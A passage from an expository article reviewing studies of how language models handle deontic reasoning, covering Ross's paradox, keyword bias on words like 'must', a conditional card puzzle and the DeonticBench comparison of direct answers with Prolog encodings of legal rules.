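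Part of this inconsistency comes from the wording of the test. In one problem, GPT-4o had to judge whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". It answered no, because a choice implies that one may also refuse. Ozeki and colleagues count this as an error, but many people would give the same answer.

The test also included the old paradoxes. Without examples, GPT-4o rejected the inference in Ross's paradox in only 40% of cases. With examples, it rejected the inference every time, but one of those examples was Ross's own, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. According to the paper's discussion, the models performed well on free choice permission, but its detailed table lists scores of 57% for GPT-4o and 0% for one Llama model.

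The right answers aren't obvious, since SDL accepts Ross's inference and rejects free choice, while Ozeki and colleagues expected the opposite answers. They also expected models to follow SDL's axiom that the obligatory is permitted. A low score can therefore mean that a model reasons badly or that it follows a different logic. With an encoded system, someone must at least choose the logic openly.

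Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that models also rely too much on deontic words. They added "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to" to everyday sentences that express no duty. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as deontic and 98% of the altered ones. The added words affected people less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating of such sentences rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

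The 98% figure may exaggerate the problem, since a sentence with "must" does at least look like a norm. But the tendency would explain the trouble with leases. It is also a reason for caution about the perfect labels in the telecommunications experiment, because a model that only looks for "must" gets every label right if duties always come with that word.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a puzzle from psychology that resembles checking for compliance. The rule is that if it is sunny, the guard must unlock the door. Four cards read "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving", and the model has to choose the ones that could reveal a violation, which are "sunny" and "guard leaving". Only three of nine models chose exactly those two. Llama 3.3 70B chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", so it would have missed a guard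 who left on a sunny day. The paper presents this problem as an example of errors, so three out of nine is not a typical success rate.

### Answering directly or writing Prolog

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a much larger set of realistic legal questions, with 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. A model either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into a Prolog program that produced the answer. Some models were first given examples of such programs.

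The table gives some results on the hardest tasks. The figures for baggage fees and tax owed are percentages of correct answers. The other rows cover yes/no questions, and their figures are scores out of 100 that give equal weight to both possible answers.

| Task | Model | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | o3 | 38 | 19 | 91 |
| Baggage fees | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 86 |
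| Tax owed | o3 | 34 | 44 | 15 |
| Tax owed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 22 | 22 |
| Claims about tax law | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 44 | 29 |
| Housing law | GPT-5.1 | 18 | 41 | 47 |
| Immigration appeals | GPT-5.1 | 72 | 66 | 61 |

Writing a program helped models with housing law, whether or not they had seen examples. It helped greatly with baggage fees when models had seen examples, but without examples most did worse than when they answered directly. For claims about tax law, writing a program usually made results worse. The hard sets contain only 28 to 80 tasks each, so the margins of error are wide, and newer models have superseded the ones tested. Incorrect Prolog programs often ran without an error message and gave the wrong answer. Human encoders risk the same kind of error, and choosing a deontic logic does not remove that risk.

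Dou and colleagues define deontic reasoning as reasoning about obligations, permissions and prohibitions under explicit rules. But most questions in their benchmark ask for an amount or a legal status, and their formal language, Prolog, has no operator for any of the three. Calculating a passenger's baggage fee, for example, resembles the rule-based reasoning that Sergot and colleagues encoded in 1986. The benchmark therefore tests whether formal encoding helps a language model, but not whether deontic operators do.

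In *DAR*, later work by largely the same group, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models look up provisions as they need them, because a model can easily miss the relevant rule in a long text full of cross-references. This improved the best results on the hard tasks, but weaker models often got worse at calculations while processing far more text. The difficulty of finding which provisions apply and how they refer to each other had also made the Supplementary Benefit regulations so hard to encode in 1986.
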